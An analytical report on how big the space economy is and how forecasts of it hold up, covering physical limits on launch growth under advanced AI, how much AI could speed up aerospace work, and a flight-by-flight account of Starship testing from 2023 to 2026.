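Commercial launch and satellites together make up less than 3% of the total in both years, though this excludes government spending on hardware. The forecast for commercial work on and around the Moon is at most $2 billion a year by 2035.

It is also unclear whether the forecast's figures include inflation. The Forum describes them as constant dollars, which would exclude it, but compares their growth with that of world output including inflation. McKinsey's *Space*, a summary of the forecast, describes the $1.8 trillion as "accounting for inflation", which could mean either. The television row suggests that the figures include inflation, because it stays flat only if rising prices offset the loss of subscribers. If they do, then at the 3% inflation the Forum assumes, $1.79 trillion in 2035 would be worth about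 $1.26 trillion in 2023 dollars, and real growth would be 6% a year.

The starting figure has changed as well. Terzi and Nicoli cite an earlier McKinsey estimate of $447 billion for 2022. The 2023 figure is 41% higher, which is too large a rise for one year of growth, so most of it must come from a broader definition of the space economy.

The people involved had some reason to prefer a broad definition. McKinsey advises companies on where to invest, and the Forum consulted leaders from Airbus, Blue Origin and Amazon's satellite business, among others. Even in their pessimistic case, the space economy grows 7% a year to reach $1.4 trillion.

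### Five totals for one year

Estimates of the space economy's present size differ almost as much as forecasts do. The highest recent estimate is in *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) by Space Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the industry. *Global Space Economy Reaches $626 Billion, Marking a New Phase of Growth* is by Novaspace, a consulting firm that sells market research. *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026) is by the Satellite Industry Association, a trade body. Two other estimates come from public bodies: ESA (2026) and the OECD, in *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026).

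| Source | Total for 2025 | What is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Space Foundation | $686 billion | Commercial revenue, including navigation apps, plus government budgets |
| Novaspace | $626 billion | Core space market plus services that rely on it |
| ESA | €564 billion | €75 billion for building and launching spacecraft, €489 billion for using them |
| OECD | $550–600 billion | Space-related revenue, "depending on scope" |
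| Satellite Industry Association | $429 billion | Satellite industry revenue plus other space spending |

Space Foundation reports that the space economy grew 12% in 2025, while the Satellite Industry Association reports 3%. Apps that use navigation devices are the largest part of Space Foundation's total and one of the fastest-growing. The association counts the devices but has no separate line for the apps.

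Navigation services and devices make up $384 billion of Space Foundation's $686 billion total, or 56%. Satellite television and radio add another 11%. Commercial satellites and uncrewed commercial launches come to $16.6 billion, or 2.4%. The new category for the Moon is $364 million, about 0.05%. Even that is too high, because it is the combined revenue of three companies, one of which, Firefly, also builds rockets. NASA pays for much of their lunar work, and since Space Foundation adds government budgets to company revenue, it probably counts those payments twice.

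### Value added instead of revenue

Adding up revenue counts some money more than once, even when government budgets are excluded. Suppose an engine maker sells $20 million of engines to a rocket company, which charges a satellite operator $70 million for a launch, and the operator sells $150 million of internet service. Total revenue is $240 million, but the operator's customers have received only $150 million of service. Value added avoids this by subtracting from each company's revenue what it paid the others, which gives 20 + 50 + 80 = $150 million.

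The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, uses this method for the US space economy. BEA's *New and Revised Statistics for the U.S. Space Economy, 2012–2021* (2023) defines value added as an industry's gross output minus the cost of its intermediate inputs. The OECD's *Strategic capabilities and competitiveness in the space economy* (2026) reports that in 2023 gross output was $240.9 billion and value added was $142.5 billion, or 0.5% of American GDP. That is about the size of the US air transportation industry.

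BEA's account may undercount satellites and rockets that companies build for themselves, since there is no sale for statisticians to observe. Any such undercount matters more each year because SpaceX now flies so many of its own satellites.

BEA's figures also show that the space economy can shrink in dollars while physical activity in space grows. The trade publication Payload noted that after inflation, the American space economy was more than $10 billion smaller in 2022 than in 2017, even though SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in bulk during that period. Television is probably a large part of the explanation, since a narrower measure in BEA (2024) that excludes satellite television, satellite radio and education grew faster over those years.

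Some studies measure how much the wider economy depends on space, instead of the size of the space economy. The OECD cites an estimate that satellite services underpin about 18% of Britain's non-financial GDP. Such estimates help in judging how much damage an outage could do. Terzi and Nicoli argue that sizing the space economy this way is like measuring Panama's economy by the $270 billion of trade that depends on its canal, when Panama's GDP is $76 billion. They would rather treat space as a place and count what people produce there.

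### How earlier forecasts are doing

In a much-quoted forecast from the late 2010s, Morgan Stanley projected that the space economy would grow from roughly $350 billion in 2016 to about $1.1 trillion in 2040. That requires growth of about 5% a year, and the bank expected satellite internet to supply at least half of that growth. Whether the forecast is on track depends on which data series one uses.

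| Series | 2016 | 2025 | Growth per year | 2040 at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite Industry Association | $339 billion | $429 billion | 2.6% | $630 billion |
| Space Foundation | $329 billion | $686 billion | 8.5% | $2.3 trillion |

The two series were only $10 billion apart in 2016. By the first, Morgan Stanley's forecast was far too optimistic. By the second, the space economy will pass $1.1 trillion in about 2031, nine years earlier than forecast. The forecast's starting figure is close to both series, so people who agree about what happened in orbit can still call it a success or a failure depending on which series they use.

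Bank of America's 2020 forecast of $1.4 trillion by 2030 looks less likely to be met. Even starting from the Space Foundation's total, revenue would have to grow 15% a year for the rest of the decade to reach it. Banks publish such research for investors and also earn fees when companies raise money. The OECD found that 40 recently listed space companies had raised more than $100 billion over ten years by selling shares and bonds.

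Readers can already check parts of the $1.8 trillion forecast too. The Forum and McKinsey expected satellite television revenue to hold steady in dollars, but Space Foundation reports that it fell 8.2% in 2025, to $66 billion. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will be about $28 billion in 2035 instead of the forecast $103 billion. The Forum and McKinsey also expected an average of 210 launches a year from 2023 to 2030. There were 324 in 2025, although the forecast may cover only commercial launches, which numbered 195.

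The Forum and McKinsey expect businesses that use navigation signals to grow 12% a year, which looks high beside a newer forecast from EUSPA, the agency that runs the European Union's satellite navigation services. SBIC Noordwijk's *New report published by EUSPA* puts the navigation market at €580 billion in 2034. ESA's figures imply about €377 billion in 2025, so EUSPA's forecast works out to growth of roughly 5% a year.

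### From $686 billion to tonnes

The first step in working out what a headline figure means physically is to count only spacecraft and launches. Space Foundation cites estimates by Eurospace, the European industry association, of $65.4 billion for all spacecraft that entered service in 2025 and $19.2 billion for all orbital launches. These estimates include government missions and total $84.6 billion, 12% of the headline figure.

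Next, divide by mass. ESA counts 2,730 tonnes launched in 2025, so the average kilogram cost about $7,000 to launch and $24,000 to build. The second average combines two very different kinds of spacecraft:

| Spacecraft | Value | Mass | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | $10.4 billion | 2,080 t | $5,000 |
| Other, mostly government | $55.0 billion | 650 t | $84,000 |

A dollar spent on commercial satellites therefore bought about 17 times as much mass as a dollar spent on the rest. If governments doubled their spending on spacecraft, the value of all spacecraft would rise by 84% and the mass by only 24%. Starlink made up 70% of the mass. Excluding Starlink, the world launched 824 tonnes, compared with an average of about 500 over the past two decades.

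The same approach gives a rough tonnage for 2035. The Forum and McKinsey expect commercial launch revenue to rise from $13 billion to $32 billion while the price per kilogram falls by 40%. The mass launched would then grow by a factor of

(32 / 13) / 0.6 ≈ 4.1

in 12 years, or 12.5% a year. That is much slower than in 2025, when the mass launched grew by 31%, according to ESA. In tonnes, the $1.8 trillion forecast is fairly conservative. But the result depends heavily on the price. If it fell by 95% instead, the same $32 billion would pay for 49 times as much mass as in 2023.

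### Revenue after AGI

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so it can stay flat while quantity rises sharply if prices fall. This already happens on a small scale. The number of satellites launched rose 65%, from 2,695 in 2024, according to Gaetani and Whalley, to 4,434 in 2025. Yet the Satellite Industry Association reports that revenue from making satellites grew only marginally.

Advanced AI could widen this gap enormously. If cheap robots and full reuse cut the price of launch to $10 per kilogram, just above the estimated cost of Starship's propellant, customers might launch a thousand times as much mass as in 2025, or 2.7 million tonnes a year instead of 2,730. Launch revenue would then be $27 billion, only 42% more than in 2025, which is about what a few years of ordinary growth would produce.

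To measure the change, statisticians would need a price index for launch itself, because correcting for general inflation wouldn't reveal it. The result would depend on which year's prices they used. At 2025 prices, those 2.7 million tonnes of launches would be worth $19 trillion.

Some expansion might produce no revenue. If an AI company built its own satellites, launched them on its own rockets and used the computing itself, it would sell nothing until it sold what the computing produced. A factory in space that made more machines for its owner would sell nothing either. Revenue could also exaggerate expansion if AI companies bid up the price of a limited number of launches.

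The published forecasts leave all of this out because they assume an ordinary economy. The Forum and McKinsey compare their forecast of 9% annual growth with 5% for world output. They mention orbital data centers only as a possibility in their optimistic case, and even in that case they expect growth to slow after 2030. At 9% a year, a thousandfold increase would take about 80 years. If AGI arrives well before 2035, the forecast can't be used as a lower or an upper limit on physical expansion.

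Before AGI, revenue still helps in estimating how much the space industry can afford to build. The relevant figures are the $28 billion that customers paid for satellite communications in 2025 and the $141 billion in government space budgets. They exclude the revenue of delivery apps, which doesn't pay for rockets.

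## Separating what AI could speed up from physical limits

Launching a thousand times as much mass would take many steps, and advanced AI would shorten some far more than others. To estimate the effect, a forecaster can list the steps between an idea and a working installation in space, note how long each takes, and ask what would shorten it. If more expert engineers would help, cognitive work limits the step. If more workers would help, the limit is physical labor, and if more factories, machines or raw material would help, it's capital and materials. Some steps only need permission. If none of these would shorten a step, a physical limit sets its length.

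Many tasks need splitting into steps first. Repairing a launch pad after an explosion, for example, involves one step of each kind: working out what failed, clearing the wreckage, getting new steel, waiting for concrete to harden and getting approval to fly again.

| | Rocket | Satellite network | Lunar factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | Designing engines, writing flight software, studying flight data | Designing satellites, planning orbits, routing traffic | Working out how to refine lunar soil, designing machines that can repair each other |
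| Physical labor | Welding tanks, fitting engines, inspecting heat-shield tiles | Assembling satellites, installing ground stations | Digging, assembly and repair, nearly all by robots |
| Capital and materials | Factories, pads, steel, propellant plants | Chips, solar cells, launches | Landers, a power supply, the first set of machines |
| Waiting imposed by nature | Endurance tests, weather | Months or years in orbit before failure rates are known | Travel, two-week nights, slow wear from dust |
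| Permission | Launch license, environmental review, closed airspace | Radio frequencies, debris plan | Launch license, rights to a site and its minerals |

### How much a partial speed-up helps

Suppose AI makes a share s of a project's time k times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

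| Share AI can speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| s = 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| s = 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If AI could speed up 70% of a ten-year project's timeline (s = 0.7), the project would still take three years even if AI did that share instantly. Once AI does its share about 10 times faster (k = 10), finding ways to raise s usually shortens the project more than further increasing k.

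The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. If two steps run side by side, shortening the quicker one saves no time. The formula also assumes that AI won't change which steps are needed, which is probably too pessimistic, since a clever design can remove a slow step.

When AI speeds up different kinds of work by different amounts, the overall speed-up is 1 divided by the sum of s/k for each kind, where s is its share of the original project time and k is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose 40% of a project's time is cognitive work that becomes 100 times faster, 30% is physical labor that becomes four times faster, and 30% is waiting and permission that don't change. The project becomes 2.6 times faster. If better robots made the labor 20 times faster instead, the project would become 3.1 times faster. If the labor were still four times faster but the waiting and permission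 time were halved, the project would become 4.4 times faster.

### What is known about s

Aerospace budgets and schedules rarely separate their figures this way, so any value of s for a whole project is mostly a guess. One step that can be split this way is the environmental review of up to 44 Starship launches a year from a pad at Kennedy Space Center. According to the FAA's *Starship-Super Heavy LC-39A Final EIS Executive Summary* (2026), the agency announced the review in May 2024 and finished it in January 2026. Two public comment periods took 97 days, about 16% of the total. If AI could have done everything else instantly, s would be 0.84 and the review would have gone about six times faster. That is an upper limit, because the remaining time included consultations in which officials had to make decisions. SpaceX also needed up to two more years to finish building at the site.

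Budgets are even less direct evidence of how much time AI could save. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that human labor makes up very roughly half the cost of producing machinery and buildings. But a company also pays people while they wait for a test, a part or a permit, so labor's share of the budget can be much larger than the share of the schedule that faster workers would save. For example, NASA paid the Space Shuttle's large workforce year-round for four or five flights a year.

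 A forecaster should therefore run the estimate at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

### Robots and human hands

Forethought expects AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work. Recordings of physical tasks are expensive to gather, and a company can run millions of copies of an AI at once but would need years to build millions of robots. Until there are enough robots, people could do the physical work with instructions from AI. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by combining three gains: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run companies, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

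These gains probably overlap, since the best-run companies tend to have the best workers. The threefold gain also comes from comparing top companies with average ones, so a company that already builds rockets faster than anyone else should expect a smaller gain. Excluding the threefold gain leaves a gain of about fourfold.

The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, but Forethought estimates that robots able to do all physical work could at first double in number in about a year. One calculation starts from American factories, which produce about half the value of their own machinery and buildings each year. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which AI management might shorten. Another starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the time and cost of building new factories lengthen the doubling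 time to a year or more.

Both calculations assume robots as dexterous as people. They date from May 2025 and describe factories on Earth, where a technician can fix a broken robot. A lunar factory would need robots that can also repair each other in abrasive dust.

### What the rocket equation demands

More workers of any kind can't change how much propellant a given engine needs to reach a given speed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation, which Epoch AI notes also ruled out gunpowder for reaching space, used the rocket equation:

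Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁).

Here Δv is the change in speed the rocket needs, vₑ the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with propellant and m₁ its mass after burning it. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Starship's methane engines have an exhaust speed of about 3.7 km/s in vacuum, so a single-stage rocket would have to start 12.7 times as heavy as it finished. Propellant would be 92% of its mass, leaving 8% for tanks, engines, heat shield and payload. A second stage helps because the rocket drops the heavy booster partway up.

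Hydrogen engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, which lowers the ratio of fueled to empty mass from 12.7 to 8.1, but hydrogen needs much bigger tanks. Ion engines have a far faster exhaust but push too weakly to lift anything off the ground.

AI could do more by making the rocket lighter. Suppose an upper stage that weighs 150 tonnes empty can carry 100 tonnes of payload to orbit. If the stage weighed 20% less, it could carry 30 tonnes more payload on the same propellant.

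Going beyond low Earth orbit multiplies the mass ratios. Landing on the Moon from that orbit takes a change in velocity of about 5.9 km/s, so each tonne that lands, including the lander itself, requires about five tonnes in orbit.

### Re-entry, distance and heat

A ship in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s, so each kilogram has 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly four times what it takes to vaporize a kilogram of iron. Ships survive re-entry because most of this energy heats the air instead of the ship. Slowing down with engines instead would take about seven tonnes of propellant for every tonne of ship. AI might develop tougher heat-shield tiles and inspect them faster, but the ship would still have to lose the same energy, and a ship returning from the Moon has twice as much per kilogram.

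The trip to the Moon takes about three days. The lowest-energy trip to Mars takes about 260 days, and a faster one requires more energy. If both planets moved in perfect circles, a ship could get there in about 125 days with 37% more propellant at departure, but it would hit the Martian atmosphere with 3.4 times the energy. Good departure dates would still be 26 months apart, so even if engineers fixed the design within a day of a failed landing, they might have to wait two years to try it. AI could partly get around this by sending several different designs at once.

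A radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and about 6 to 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back. This delay makes remote control from Earth slow or impossible, but AI running on site would remove most of the problem.

Machines in space can lose heat only by radiating it, but hotter radiators shed far more. A panel at 727°C would shed more than 100 times as much heat per square meter as one at 40°C, a suitable temperature for cooling chips. A lunar smelter could therefore use much smaller radiators than a data center of the same power, and chips that could run hotter would let the data center use smaller radiators too.

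### Propellant for a million and a billion tonnes

*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025) puts the propellant for one Starship launch at 3,870 tonnes of liquid oxygen and 1,030 tonnes of liquid methane. If the launch carries 100 tonnes of payload, each tonne of payload requires about 10 tonnes of methane and 39 tonnes of oxygen. The world produces about 3 billion tonnes of natural gas a year.

| | A million tonnes a year | A billion tonnes a year |
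|---|---|---|
| Launches | 10,000, one every 53 minutes | 10 million, one every 3 seconds |
| Methane | 10 million t | 10 billion t |
| Share of world gas output | 0.3% | 340% |
| Oxygen | 39 million t | 39 billion t |
| Carbon dioxide from burning the methane | 28 million t | 28 billion t |

A larger rocket changes these totals less than one might expect. FAA's *Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for SpaceX Starship/Super Heavy Vehicle Increased Cadence* (2025) lists 6,750 tonnes of propellant for an upgraded Starship. If that version carries 200 tonnes, it needs about 7 tonnes of methane per tonne of payload. Some methane boils off or stays in the tanks, so each launch requires more than the rocket burns. NASASpaceflight (2025) describes planned storage of 5,000 tonnes of methane at another Florida pad as enough for about 2.5 launches, or 2,000 tonnes per launch. With a 200-tonne payload,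 that is again about 10 tonnes of methane per tonne of payload.

Producing a million tonnes of propellant a year is an ordinary industrial problem. Thunder Said Energy's *Starship space launch* calculates that hourly launches would need $20 billion of equipment and 1.4 gigawatts of power for compression. According to the FAA, SpaceX already plans to separate oxygen from the air and liquefy natural gas at its Kennedy Space Center pad.

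At a billion tonnes a year, rockets would need more than three times the gas the world now produces, and compression alone would take nearly half as much electricity as the world now generates. If launches doubled every year, as they might with enough robots, they would grow from a million tonnes a year to a billion, and so reach this limit, within about ten years.

### Ozone and climate

Air pollution from launches could become a problem well before the gas runs short. *Space Sustainability* (2026) cites an estimate that a typical rocket burns two thirds of its propellant above the tropopause, the top of the layer where weather happens. Pollution lasts much longer up there because rain doesn't wash it out.

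| Study | What flies | Launches a year | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vliex, van 't Hoff and Dedoussi (2026), in *The Role of Propellant Type, Re-Entry, and Plume Reactions* | The rockets of 2022 | 186 | About 0.03% less ozone |
| Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025), in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* | The mix of rockets in 2019 | 2,040 | 0.29% less ozone |
| Larson, Portmann and colleagues, in *Global atmospheric response to emissions from a proposed reusable space launch system* | Reusable hydrogen spaceplanes | 100,000 | 0.5% less ozone |
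| Tsigaridis, Field and colleagues, in *Composition and Climate Impacts of increasing launches to Low Earth Orbit* | Methane rockets carrying 80 tonnes | 10,000 | Stratosphere up to 5°C warmer |

The ozone layer has been recovering by about 0.3% a decade, so the loss that Revell and colleagues calculate would cancel roughly ten years of recovery. They attribute the loss mainly to soot and to chlorine from solid-fuel rockets. Starship burns no solid fuel, so their result can't simply be scaled up to a Starship fleet.

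They also left out the ozone-destroying nitrogen oxides that form when returning objects heat the air. Vliex and colleagues attribute 88% of the ozone loss in 2022 to these gases. They assume that a reusable vehicle produces nitrogen oxides equal to 17.5% of its mass, and that an object burning up produces an amount equal to its full mass.

These ratios allow a rough estimate for a million tonnes a year. If the returning ships weigh 100 tonnes each, 10,000 landings would make 175,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. Re-entry made nearly a million tonnes in the study by Larson and colleagues, so by proportion the ships might destroy about 0.1% of the ozone. If operators eventually let a million tonnes of dead satellites burn up each year, those would add a million tonnes of nitrogen oxides and perhaps 0.5% more ozone loss, so the satellites would do more damage than the rockets. At a billion tonnes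 a year, emissions would be far beyond anything these studies modeled. In Larson and colleagues' largest case, a million flights already destroyed about 4% of the ozone.

Soot is the biggest unknown. Tsigaridis and colleagues modeled 10,000 launches, which would carry 800,000 tonnes to orbit and emit about five times as much soot as all aircraft. The soot would absorb sunlight and warm the stratosphere. Nobody had published a measurement of how much soot methane engines make, so the researchers assumed a quarter of the usual figure for kerosene. If the true figure is much lower, most of the warming disappears, so measuring the exhaust of a methane engine would improve the forecast more than another climate model would.

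Carbon dioxide matters less at first. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that launching a 10-kilogram, 2-kilowatt computer on Starship would emit 330 kilograms, compared with about 8,000 kilograms a year for running it on gas power on Earth. That weight is implausibly low, but launching a computer eight times as heavy would still emit less than running it on gas power for four months, leaving aside the emissions from making the satellite and the propellant. Launching a billion tonnes a year, however, would emit 28 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about three quarters of what the world now emits from fossil fuels.

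### Which limits are soft

Gas supply is a soft limit, because factories can make methane from water and carbon dioxide taken from the air. Capturing that carbon dioxide would also offset what is released when the methane burns. If the process is 50% efficient, making enough fuel to launch a million tonnes to orbit each year would take about 33 gigawatts of electricity. A billion tonnes a year would take 33 terawatts, more than the world's total energy use today. Synthetic methane would not reduce nitrogen oxides from re-entry, though a purer fuel might produce less soot.

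Some of the atmospheric damage is avoidable too. The Space Review's *Space launch and reentry environmental concerns are real, but can be mitigated* argues that newer rockets such as Starship may fly more often and still have a lower impact. Launch companies can stop using solid fuel and design engines that make less soot, and operators could keep satellites working longer or bring them back for reuse. Nitrogen oxides are harder to avoid because they form in the air heated by any spacecraft that brakes in the atmosphere.

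Other launch methods could avoid the rocket equation but would still have to supply the energy of the orbit, about 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Starship burns methane containing more than 140 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of cargo. An electric launcher that wasted half its power would need about 2 terawatts to launch a billion tonnes a year, a small fraction of the power needed to make synthetic methane for rockets carrying the same mass. Nobody has built an electric launcher that can reach orbit, and on Earth it would have to fire its cargo through thick air at enormous speed. The Moon has no air, and leaving it takes less than one kilowatt-hour per kilogram.

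## Estimating the time AI saves in design and the time testing still takes

Designing hardware is cognitive work, so AI should shorten it more than most other steps. Programs can already turn a list of requirements into a finished shape within days, but engineers still have to build and test the result. SpaceX's 15 Starship flights between April 2023 and November 2026 give a public record of how long that takes for a new rocket.

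### From requirements to a printed part

In generative design, an engineer specifies a part's material and attachment points, the loads it must carry and the space it may fill. The software divides that space into small cells and calculates the stress in each. It removes material from cells that carry little load and repeats the calculation until removing more would make the part too weak.

Computational engineering starts from rules, which engineers write as computer code. For example, the wall of a cylindrical chamber needs a thickness of roughly

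p × r / σ,

where p is the pressure inside, r the radius and σ the stress the metal can safely bear. At 50 bar, with a radius of 5 centimeters and a safe stress of 100 megapascals, that gives 2.5 millimeters. If a customer asks for twice the pressure, the program doubles the thickness and redraws the cooling channels and pipes to fit.

With either method, engineers then simulate the design and often 3D-print it. Printing saves the time needed to make molds and tools, and it can produce internal channels that cutting tools can't reach.

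LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has some of the best-known results. In June 2024 it fired a rocket engine that its program Noyron had designed in less than two weeks. The engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust and ran for 12 seconds. The company says it worked on the first attempt. That December, LEAP 71 fired an aerospike with the same thrust, a type of engine whose inside-out nozzle is hard to cool.

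Starship's Raptor 3 produces about 550 times as much thrust as the engine LEAP 71 designed with its Noyron software. On a Starship launch, most of the booster's engines burn for more than two minutes, and some then have to restart twice. A 12-second run shows that the design works but gives little information about wear. The two-week figure also excludes the time LEAP 71's engineers spent writing Noyron.

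Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses generative design for brackets and mounts, which he calls evolved structures. These parts weigh up to two thirds less than conventional ones, and a prototype can be ready in a week. The weight saving applies only to those parts, so if brackets made up 5% of a spacecraft's mass, making them all two thirds lighter would cut the total by about 3%. McClelland also found that the software sometimes made parts too thin, so people still had to check them.

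Neither case shows what machine learning can do. Noyron follows rules that people wrote, and the same requirements always produce the same engine. When a test fails, engineers can correct the rule and improve every later design. A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples and might predict within a second what a simulation takes a day to calculate. But it can be badly wrong about designs that differ from its examples, as new rocket designs often do.

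Language-model agents could use both kinds of software. They could write the rules, run the simulations, read the results and revise the design. This would save the most time on a new kind of machine, for which nobody has written rules yet.

### What engineers learn from tests

A simulation covers only the effects its authors included, at the level of detail their computers can handle. Five kinds of problem still often show up first in tests.

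Combustion instability occurs when pressure waves in an engine strengthen the burning that causes them, which can destroy the engine in a fraction of a second. Engineers working on the Saturn V's main engine in the 1960s ran about 2,000 full-scale tests to solve this, setting off small bombs inside the chamber to see whether the waves died out. Simulations are much better now, but they still have to approximate the turbulence and chemistry.

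Small steps and gaps between heat-shield tiles can make the air flow turbulent, which heats the surface much more. Starship has about 18,000 tiles. After Flight 13, white streaks along their edges suggested that hot gas had got into the seams, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX launches Starship test flight ‘lucky number 13’* (2026). *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that Dan Rasky, a former NASA heat-shield engineer, considers the present design "a dead-end for all missions that require full and rapid reusability". On Flight 13, SpaceX tried several ways of attaching tiles and used special tiles to measure the loads on them.

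Repeated heating and loading cause fatigue, which cracks metal at a rate that depends on tiny flaws. Engineers can speed up some fatigue tests, but it's hard to reproduce everything an engine goes through in 50 flights without running it for about as long as those flights take.

**Manufacturing defects.** Simulating a rocket's design doesn't reveal defects in the welds and valves of the rocket that is actually built. In November 2025, a gas tank burst inside a new Starship booster during a pressure test and wrecked the booster. AI inspection could catch more defects, but only those that show up in a scan.

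**Interactions between systems.** As the stages separated on Flight 12, the upper stage's engines turned the booster about 90 degrees away from the planned direction, and the booster suffered heat damage. Wrong settings in the engine alarms also contributed to its loss, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). SpaceX then changed the alarms to match flight conditions with many engines running, according to Spaceflight Now's *Post-ignition anomaly causes abort of SpaceX’s Starship Flight 13* (2026).

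### Fifteen Starship flights

The table lists each flight's main new test and main problems, and some of the changes SpaceX made afterwards. "Actions" are the corrective actions in an investigation the FAA oversaw.

| Flight | Days since last | New in the test | What went wrong | Changed for the next flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Apr 2023 | – | First launch | Both stages lost, pad damaged | 63 actions, including a stronger pad |
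| 2, Nov 2023 | 212 | Separation with the ship's engines firing | Both stages lost | 17 actions |
| 3, Mar 2024 | 117 | Moving propellant inside the ship | Ship rolled out of control; both stages lost | More thrusters to control roll |
| 4, Jun 2024 | 84 | Soft landing of both stages at sea | Heat damaged a flap | Backup layer under the tiles |
| 5, Oct 2024 | 129 | Booster catch | Minor damage to both stages | Some tiles removed as a test |
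| 6, Nov 2024 | 37 | Engine restart in space | Tower damage ruled out a catch | New version of the ship |
| 7, Jan 2025 | 58 | Version 2 ship | Propellant leak, ship lost | 11 actions |
| 8, Mar 2025 | 49 | Repeat of Flight 7's tests | Engine failure, ship lost | 8 actions |
| 9, May 2025 | 82 | Reused booster | Leak in the ship; both stages lost | Fuel-tank part redesigned |
| 10, Aug 2025 | 91 | First release of dummy satellites | Heat damage near the ship's engines | New engine sequence for booster landing |
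| 11, Oct 2025 | 48 | Second reused booster | One engine restarted late | Version 3 and a new pad |
| 12, May 2026 | 221 | Version 3 | Booster crashed, one ship engine stopped | 4 actions |
| 13, Jul 2026 | 63 | Release of working satellites | Booster engines failed to restart | Upgraded pad equipment |
| 14, Sep 2026 | 66 | Reaching orbit | One engine on each stage stopped early | Ship sent back to the tower |
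| 15, Nov 2026 | 46 | Catching both stages | Booster lost, ship caught | Flight 16 planned for December |

The median interval is 74 days, and the three most recent average 58. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, is aiming for a launch every month.

The official lists of corrective actions have become shorter, from 63 after the first flight (FAA, 2023) to four after Flight 12. That may reflect a better rocket, but the counts are hard to compare because one action can mean redesigning a launch pad and another changing a setting. The 17 actions after Flight 2 included updating the computer model of the control system, according to FLYING's *FAA Closes Investigation Into SpaceX Starship Explosion*, so engineers used that flight test to correct the simulation.

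Some problems took more than one attempt to fix. SpaceX blamed a blocked oxygen filter for the loss of Flight 2's booster and found blocked filters again after Flight 3. After Flight 12, it changed the hardware to make the booster's engines restart more reliably. The next booster flew back toward the coast as planned, but too few of its engines restarted for the landing.

Finding the cause of a failure can also be difficult. While the ship was still in orbit, a SpaceX spokesperson blamed a guidance issue, according to Malik's *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* (2026). A day later, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026) reported SpaceX's explanation that the booster had too little fuel, which cut short the burn that sends it back. Both could be true, since a short burn would leave the booster off course.

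### Where the days between flights went

SpaceX doesn't publish a breakdown, but dated reports allow a rough one for five of the intervals.

| Interval | Days | Approximate division |
|---|---|---|
| Flights 1 to 2 | 212 | 141 until the FAA closed its investigation, 71 for remaining repairs and the license |
| Flights 4 to 5 | 129 | 43 to 73 with the rocket ready, by SpaceX's account, and waiting for permission |
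| Flights 11 to 12 | 221 | 45 before assembly of the replacement booster began, 27 to assemble it, 149 to test and prepare it and the new pad |
| Flights 12 to 13 | 63 | 52 for analysis, repairs and FAA review together, 3 until the first launch attempt, 8 for an engine swap and weather |
| Flights 13 to 14 | 66 | 35 until the last major engine test, 25 until the planned launch date, 6 of further delay |

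Building seems to have taken a small part of the time. SpaceX assembled Flight 12's booster in four weeks, though it had made many of the parts earlier, and then needed five more months to launch it. SpaceX also builds vehicles in parallel. Flight 14's booster passed its pressure tests before Flight 13 flew, according to *Starship Flight 14*, a post on the blog of the retailer BASENOR.

The time repairs take is easiest to see after a failed launch attempt. Ars Technica's *Rocket Report* (2026) describes how SpaceX rolled a booster back to its hangar and swapped engines after four didn't start on 16 July 2026. The rollback and engine swap took most of the eight days before Flight 13 launched.

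The time spent waiting for permission is hard to separate from the time spent on analysis because the two overlap. The FAA grounded Starship after Flight 12, but isstracker.pl's *FAA requires mishap investigation into latest Starship launch* points out that SpaceX would probably have investigated before flying again anyway. Up to Flight 13, the median wait for the next flight was 84 days after flights with a required investigation and 53 days after the others, excluding Flight 4, on which accounts differ. The rocket also needed more repairs after the flights with a required investigation, so the FAA can't be responsible for the whole difference.

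Flight 5 is the clearest case of waiting for permission. SpaceX had been ready since August 2024, according to FLYING's *SpaceX Takes Aim at FAA After Latest Starship Launch Delay*, and launched the day after approval in October. That suggests the wait for permission took between a third and just over half of the time between Flights 4 and 5. The FAA attributed the delay to unresolved environmental questions, including a larger area affected by the sonic boom.

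Regulators have since shortened the wait for approval without AI. When the FAA approved Flight 5, it also approved the changes planned for Flight 6 (*FAA Approves Starship IFT-5 Test Flight Tomorrow*), which flew only 37 days after Flight 5. Before Flight 7, the agency agreed on a list of possible failures that would not require an investigation (Wccftech's *SpaceX Secures FAA Starship Flight 7 License “Well Ahead” Of Launch Date*). It then allowed Flight 8 while the investigation of Flight 7 was still open (FLYING's *As SpaceX Continues Starship Investigation, FAA Authorizes Return to Flight*). Flight 8 also lost its ship, so faster approval did not produce a working ship sooner.

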